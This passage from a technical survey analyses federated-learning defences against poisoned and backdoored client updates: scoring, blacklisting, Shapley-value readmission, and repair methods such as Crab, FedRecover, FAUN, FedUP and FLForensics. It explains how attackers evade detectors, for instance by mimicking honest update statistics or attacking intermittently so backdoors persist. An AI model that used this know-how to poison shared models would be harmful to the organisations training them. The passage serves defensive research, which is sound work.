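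Soft exclusion lets an attacker keep some influence. If three of ten participants are attackers with a score of 0.3, each has a weight of 0.6, and they hold 20% of the total weight instead of 30%. The published algorithm multiplies updates by the score itself, which is harsher. FLARE limits this influence further by clipping every update to the median length. But the threshold falls when many clients look suspicious, to avoid excluding too many. If 40% of participants look suspicious, the threshold drops by 0.2, which makes the server more lenient when it may be under heavy attack.

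Attackers who imitated the statistics of honest updates defeated the system on two of three datasets. Accuracy fell to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN. Leniency wasn't to blame, because the version without soft exclusion did even worse, at 13.1% and 11.4%. The scores simply failed to pick out the attackers. (The paper's F1 scores, which it presents as detection results, probably measure the image classifier instead, since they include a score of 0.96 for a run with no attackers to detect.)

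### Waiting for repeated flags

A server can also wait for a run of bad rounds before banning a client. In *FedTrident*, every vehicle starts with a rating of 0.80 out of a maximum of 1.00. A good round adds 0.05. A flag subtracts 0.15 times the number of consecutive flags the vehicle has received, including the current one. The server blacklists the vehicle when its rating reaches zero.

Three flags in a row lower a new vehicle's rating to 0.65, then 0.35, then below zero. A vehicle with the maximum rating drops below zero on the fourth consecutive flag. An isolated flag lowers the rating by only 0.15, which three good rounds restore.

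The table compares how likely this rule and simple bans are to remove an honest client by the time it has taken part in the stated number of rounds, assuming its flags are independent.

| Rule | Flagged 1% of the time, 100 rounds | Flagged 30% of the time, 10 rounds | Flagged 30% of the time, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at the first flag | 63% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Ban at the third flag | 8% | 62% | Almost 100% |
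| FedTrident's rating | Below 0.001% | 17% | About 90% |

Occasional mistakes almost never get an honest client banned, even over a long training run, but the rating only delays the removal of one with rare data.

The experiments were short enough for that delay to matter. They had 100 vehicles and 60 rounds with 20 participants each, so a vehicle took part about 12 times if the server didn't ban it. Thirty vehicles were malicious and labelled hazardous roads as safe, for instance water as dry. Adding the blacklist to the detector helped the model recognise more of these hazardous images, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across three network types and three classification tasks. The attack success rate fell by 4.6 points, and overall accuracy rose by 1.1.

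The evaluation of FedTrident doesn't count how many honest vehicles end up on the blacklist. FedTrident's detector, like DROP's, always forms two clusters, and it treats the denser one as malicious. Once the attackers are gone, honest vehicles with very similar data could therefore be flagged several times in a row.

Allowing occasional flags also helps an attacker who spaces out its harmful rounds. A client flagged in one of every four rounds ends up with the same rating, and every harmful update that the detector misses raises it.

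### Judging excluded clients again

FedSV lets a client that was excluded by mistake return. All clients, including excluded ones, keep training, and the server recalculates their scores. A client returns as soon as its score is good enough. The server can recalculate less often to save time.

The score is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a group's success among its members. Here it is the average amount by which a client improves test accuracy when it joins a group of others, taken over every order in which the clients could join:

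$$\text{SV}_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(\text{clients before } i \text{ in } \pi, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{clients before } i \text{ in } \pi)\right]$$

The sum runs over all orders π of the *N* clients, and *v* is the accuracy of a group's combined model.

Suppose an untrained model is 10% accurate. A and B have similar common data, and C has rare data. The groups reach the following accuracies:

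| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 60% |
| C alone | 30% |
| A and B | 62% |
| A and C, or B and C | 80% |
| All three | 82% |

C's model looks poor on its own, but C adds 20 points to every group it joins, so its Shapley value is 20. A adds 50 points if it joins before B and 2 if it joins after, so its average is 26, as is B's. C therefore scores almost as well as the others. A client that flipped the sign of its model would lower most groups' accuracy and get a low or negative score.

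The calculation takes a lot of computation because twenty clients can form about a million groups. FedSV therefore samples orders of clients at random and pairs each with its reverse to reduce the error. The server also needs test data that include the rare class, because otherwise C would appear to contribute nothing.

In the experiments with three digits per client, FedSV's loss stayed close to that of averaging without attackers, even when just over half of the clients were malicious. In all 20 simulations of each setting, it kept at least 80% of the attack-free accuracy, which was the threshold for a successful defence. But the server splits the scores into a high and a low group whenever this reduces their spread by more than a set penalty, and the experiments set the penalty to zero. Splitting the scores never increases their spread, so with no penalty the server leaves out the low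 group even if every client is honest.

An attacker can return just as easily as an honest client, because the latest Shapley value has a weight of 0.7 in the running score. If the old score gets the other 0.3, a bad round's share of the score shrinks to about 6% after two more rounds. This does little harm if the next attack also lowers test accuracy, because the server would detect that at once. A backdoor hardly changes accuracy on clean data, so the score protects less well against it. The researchers say that their backdoor results were similar, but they present only the sign-flipping results.

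### When the server misses an attacker

Mistaking an attacker for an honest client also does more harm the longer the decision stands. The table shows per-client averages for four rules over 100 rounds, assuming that errors are independent and that attackers send a harmful update every time.

| Rule | Updates lost, honest client flagged 1% of the time | Updates lost, honest client flagged 30% of the time | Harmful updates accepted, attacker caught 90% of the time |
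|---|---|---|---|
| One check before training | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Screening every round | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Ban at the third flag | 3 | 93 | 0.3 |
| Ban at the first flag | 37 | 98 | 0.1 |

A single check and per-round screening let through the same number of harmful updates on average, but spread them differently across attackers. A single check lets one attacker in ten send all 100 of its harmful updates, while per-round screening lets every attacker get about ten through. Ten may be enough to plant a backdoor, since Zeng and colleagues planted one in five rounds.

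Bans reduce the number of accepted harmful updates by a factor of 30 or more. Banning clients at the first flag instead of the third barely improves protection against attackers, but makes ordinary honest clients lose 12 times as many updates. A server that bans clients should therefore wait for a few flags if its detector is this good. If the detector catches only half of the harmful updates, an attacker gets an average of three through before its third flag.

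The independence assumption fails for attackers as well. A recall of 90% may mean that the detector always catches the same nine attackers out of ten and never catches the tenth. All four rules then accept an average of ten harmful updates per attacker, all from the attacker the detector can't catch.

Missed attackers can hurt rare classes most. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a study aimed at banks and hospitals, an attack on plain averaging lowered overall accuracy from 84% to 68%. The F1 score for the minority class fell from 0.72 to 0.03, so the model had almost stopped recognising it. A robust combining rule brought accuracy back to 77% but the F1 score only to 0.39. The study doesn't show how much of the remaining gap came from the attackers and how much from honest updates that the rule discarded. A server that relaxes its screening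 to protect clients with rare data may let in attackers who make the model worse for those same clients.

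## Does removing a client undo the harm it has already done?

A ban stops a client's future updates, but the harmful updates the server already accepted have changed the model, and every later round builds on it. A client excluded before training never affects the model. After a late ban, the harm remains unless training by honest clients removes it or the server repairs the model.

### Why honest training may not remove the harm

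Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, studied what happens after an attack stops. They define the attack's effect δ as the difference between the model that training would have produced without the attack and the actual model. By their estimate, one step of honest training on one client changes the effect to

$$\delta_{\text{new}} \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta_{\text{old}}$$

where η is the learning rate and *H* is the curvature of the honest client's loss. Suppose η is 0.1. In a direction with curvature 2, each step removes 20% of the effect, and only 11% remains after ten steps. With curvature 0.01, it takes about 690 steps to halve the effect, and with zero curvature the effect never fades. Honest training corrects only what raises the loss on honest data, and a backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in those data.

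In the experiments, ten clients took part in each round. In about a tenth of the rounds, five of them were attackers who trained the model to misclassify chosen images. When they targeted ten images and the server combined the clients' updates using the coordinate-wise median, the effect took five to eight rounds to wear off. When they targeted a single image, it lasted more than ten rounds, even with a trimmed mean that discarded 80% of the values.

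In Sun and colleagues' remedy, each honest client adds random noise during local training to the parameters whose gradients barely change, where an attack's effect can persist. The server doesn't need to identify any attackers. The noise removed the effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five when they didn't, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

### How long a backdoor can last

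Some recent backdoors last far longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds before the server removed them. The paper's new backdoor then remained stable for over 1,000 rounds, while two older types gradually declined. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked within a 100-round window, and the backdoor still worked on over 90% of inputs with the trigger when the experiment ended about 900 rounds later.

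Backdoors can last longer when the attacker attacks less often. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that backdoors from continuous attacks took 53 rounds on average to settle below a 25% success rate, while those from occasional attacks took 250. One backdoor from occasional attacks did not settle below 20% in 919 rounds. The attacks in all three papers were designed to be durable or hard to detect, so a typical backdoor may fade sooner. But server operators can't assume that a few dozen honest rounds will be enough to undo the harm.

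### Restarting or going back to a saved model

Suppose one client attacks from round 20 onwards in a 100-round training run, and the server bans it after round 80. The simplest repair is to discard the model and start again without that client. The server needs no stored data, but the honest clients have to repeat all 80 rounds.

If the server has saved the global model after every round, it can return to the round 19 model and repeat only 61 rounds. If it saves a model every ten rounds, the last clean one is from round 10, so it repeats 70. Either way, the server needs to know when the attack began. If it wrongly concludes that the attack began in round 40, it returns to a model that already contains 20 rounds of harm.

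*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that chooses which saved model to return to without knowing when the attack began. During training, the server keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, from each, the 70% of client updates closest in direction to the combined update. After a ban, it calculates how much the banned clients influenced each saved model and returns to the latest one where their influence is at most 30% of the honest clients'.

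The honest clients then retrain, but only for the stored rounds. The server keeps the direction of each client's new update and scales it to the length of that client's old update. If Crab went back to round 19 in the example, it would repeat about 37 rounds. It might go back further, because its measure of influence also includes the removed client's honest updates from before round 20.

In tests with 20 clients and 40 rounds, half of the clients planted a backdoor that lowered accuracy on MNIST to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, while restarting training raised it to 93.3%. When Jiang and colleagues increased the permitted influence from 30% to 90%, Crab went back to a later saved model that already contained the backdoor, so accuracy fell noticeably.

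Crab's storage rule also disadvantages honest clients with rare data. Their updates often point away from the combined update, so the server is less likely to store them and use them in the repair.

### FedRecover: rebuilding the training from stored updates

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) restarts training from the initial model, but the server estimates most of the honest clients' updates. To do this, the server has to store every global model and every update from the original training. It can't just replay the honest updates, because clients computed them for a poisoned model. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting model did hardly better than guessing.

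The server therefore corrects each stored gradient for the difference between the rebuilt model $\hat w_t$ and the original model $\bar w_t$:

$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, and a client originally sent a gradient of 0.6 when that parameter was 2.0. If the parameter is 1.5 at the same point in the rebuilt training, and the estimated curvature is 0.8, the server estimates the client's gradient as 0.6 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 0.2.

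Cao and colleagues found that using one curvature estimate for all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the rebuilt model close to random guessing, so FedRecover estimates curvature separately for each client.

Errors in the estimates accumulate, so the clients still compute real updates in some rounds. By default, these are the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five, which makes 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 of the 80 rounds in the example. The server also requests a real update from any client whose estimate is suspiciously large, which happens more often when data are heterogeneous.

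In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and a restart both reduced its success rate to 1% and left the model with a 7% error rate, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients than a restart did. The saving was larger than in the example because training lasted 2,000 rounds, so the 25 fixed rounds were a smaller share of the total.

The server does much more work in exchange. It stored up to 200 GB in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a federation of a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need about 100 TB of storage for a fairly small image model.

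### Unlearning: removing one client's contribution

Unlearning methods start from the poisoned model and try to remove a client's contribution without repeating the training. In FAUN, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, the server works as follows:

1. It averages the banned client's last ten updates to estimate the direction in which the client was pushing the model.
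2. It adjusts this direction to make it as harmful as possible, within a limit, on a small clean dataset of its own.
3. For ten rounds, it pushes the model the opposite way while the honest clients continue training.
4. The honest clients then train normally for another 40 rounds.

(The published formula gives the correction in step 3 the same sign as an ordinary training step, which would repeat the harmful updates instead of reversing them. This is probably a misprint.)

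Zhao and colleagues compared FAUN with other repair methods on MNIST after 200 rounds of training in which six of the 20 clients were attackers. FedEraser, an older method, rescales new updates as Crab does but starts from the initial model.

| Repair | Accuracy after an attack on accuracy | Backdoor success | Accuracy after a backdoor attack | Time, backdoor repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
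| Restart | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |

FedRecover is designed to save clients work, but it took longer than a restart here. The times include the server's calculations but no waiting for slow phones, because the experiment was a simulation. The comparison also omits the least computationally demanding alternative, 50 rounds of ordinary training by honest clients from the poisoned model, so it's unclear how much of FAUN's success comes from steps 1 to 3.

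*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) needs only the models that clients sent in the last round. The server averages the honest models and the malicious ones separately, squares the difference between the two averages for each weight, and multiplies it by the weight's value in the global model. Suppose a weight is 0.8 in the honest average, −0.4 in the malicious one and 0.7 in the global model. Its score is 1.2² × 0.7, or about 1. A weight that is 0.5 in the global model and differs by only 0.05 between the two averages scores about 0.001. The server sets the highest-scoring 1% to 15% of weights in each main layer to zero, with the percentage depending on how similar the clients' data are. A few rounds of training by honest clients then restore what the model lost.

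FAUN and FedUP both depend on a client's recent updates, which is a problem when the client attacks only intermittently. If the client's last ten updates were honest, FAUN reverses honest work. If the client's last update was honest, FedUP has little evidence of which weights the client corrupted.

The table shows what each repair would require in the example.

| Repair | What the server must store | Old rounds that clients repeat |
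|---|---|---|
| Restart | Nothing | 80 |
| Return to round 19 | Global models | 61 |
| Crab, from round 19 | Selected models and 42% of the updates | About 37 |
| FedRecover | All models and updates | At least 30 |
| FAUN | Each client's last ten updates | None, but 50 new rounds in tests |
| FedUP | The last round's models | None, but a few new rounds |

FAUN has to keep recent updates from every client because the server might later ban any of them. With secure aggregation, only the first two repairs are possible, since the others need individual updates.

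Attackers the server has missed can also interfere with the repair. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Liu and Ma (2025) showed that malicious updates sent during unlearning can keep the model poisoned, and proposed a method that provably withstands them. Attackers might also provoke one repair after another to disrupt training. FedUP therefore waits a minimum number of rounds between repairs, for example ten, and then handles all the clients banned in that time together.

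### FLForensics: tracing the attackers after deployment

Sometimes the first sign of an attack is a mistake by the finished model. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, traces one misclassified input back to the clients responsible. Unlike the method for tracing intermittent backdoors described earlier, it uses the clients' stored updates. By default, the server saves the global model and all updates every ten rounds.

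Suppose the model classifies a picture of a truck with a trigger as a bird. For each client *i*, the server estimates how much its updates made this mistake more likely:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^i$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is the label "bird", $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t^i$ is the client's update. The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. The score is high if the client's updates lowered the loss for calling this picture a bird.

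An honest client with many bird photographs can also score high because its updates make the model more likely to label any image a bird. The server therefore calculates a second score with a random image in place of the truck. The honest client scores high on both, while an attacker scores high mainly on the truck. The server clusters the clients by their two scores, sets aside clusters with a low first score, and flags the remaining clusters whose second score is small relative to the first.

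The main tests covered five datasets and three attacks, mostly with 20 attackers among 100 clients. FLForensics classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly. When it used only the first score, it wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients in many tests. The stored data for CIFAR-10 took 15 GB.

FLForensics also found every attacker when the attacks came only every second or fifth round. This may have been an easy test, because every saved round contained an attack if the attacks and the saved rounds followed the same schedule. When each attacker instead decided at random whether to attack, FLForensics missed 10% of those who attacked in half of the rounds and 35% of those who attacked in a fifth. In the last case, the backdoor worked only 20% of the time.

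Tracing identifies clients but doesn't repair the model. In one test, retraining without the flagged clients lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, even though FLForensics had missed two of the 20 attackers. Tracing doesn't work for attacks that lower overall accuracy, because those leave no particular input to trace.

### If the removed client was honest

Banning an honest client without repairing the model leaves the client's earlier contribution in place, although it may fade. Restarting training removes the contribution completely, and going back to a saved model removes everything the client contributed after the save. FedRecover also rebuilds the model without the client. In tests where the server wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients, FedRecover's error rate stayed close to that of a restart without the same clients. But the overall error rate is a poor measure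 of how well the model handles rare classes that only the removed clients had.

Unlearning can do more damage because it moves the model opposite to the client's updates, or deletes the weights on which the client differs most from the others. If an honest client has rare data, those may be the weights that encode the rare cases. Romandini and colleagues acknowledge that lost knowledge is harder to recover when clients' data are heterogeneous, since it may be unique to one client.

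If the server removed a client by mistake, it can readmit the client, but the model has to learn from that client's data again. A server that kept a copy of the model from before the repair can go back to it, but loses any training since then.

### What a late ban costs

A later ban leaves more rounds to repair. The table shows how many rounds honest clients repeat if the attack starts in round 20.

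| Ban after round | Restart | Return to round 19 | FedRecover, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 11 | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 61 | 30 |
| 500 | 500 | 481 | 72 |

Going back to a saved model takes the least work if the ban comes early, provided that the server knows when the attack began. FedRecover saves clients far more work when the ban comes late, but the server has to store updates throughout training.

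Requiring several flags before a ban delays removal, especially when clients take part rarely. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, a client needs about 30 rounds to collect three flags, even if the detector catches it every time. In FedTrident, which draws 20 of 100 vehicles, it needs about 15 rounds.

This delay does little harm if the server also leaves out each flagged update, because only updates the detector misses reach the model. It does much more harm in a defence that acts only through bans. FLDetector, for example, restarts training after a detection, so a detection in round 80 means 80 rounds of training are lost. SafeguardSGD instead continues from the current model. Its limits protect the model's general accuracy, but a backdoor planted before the ban may remain.
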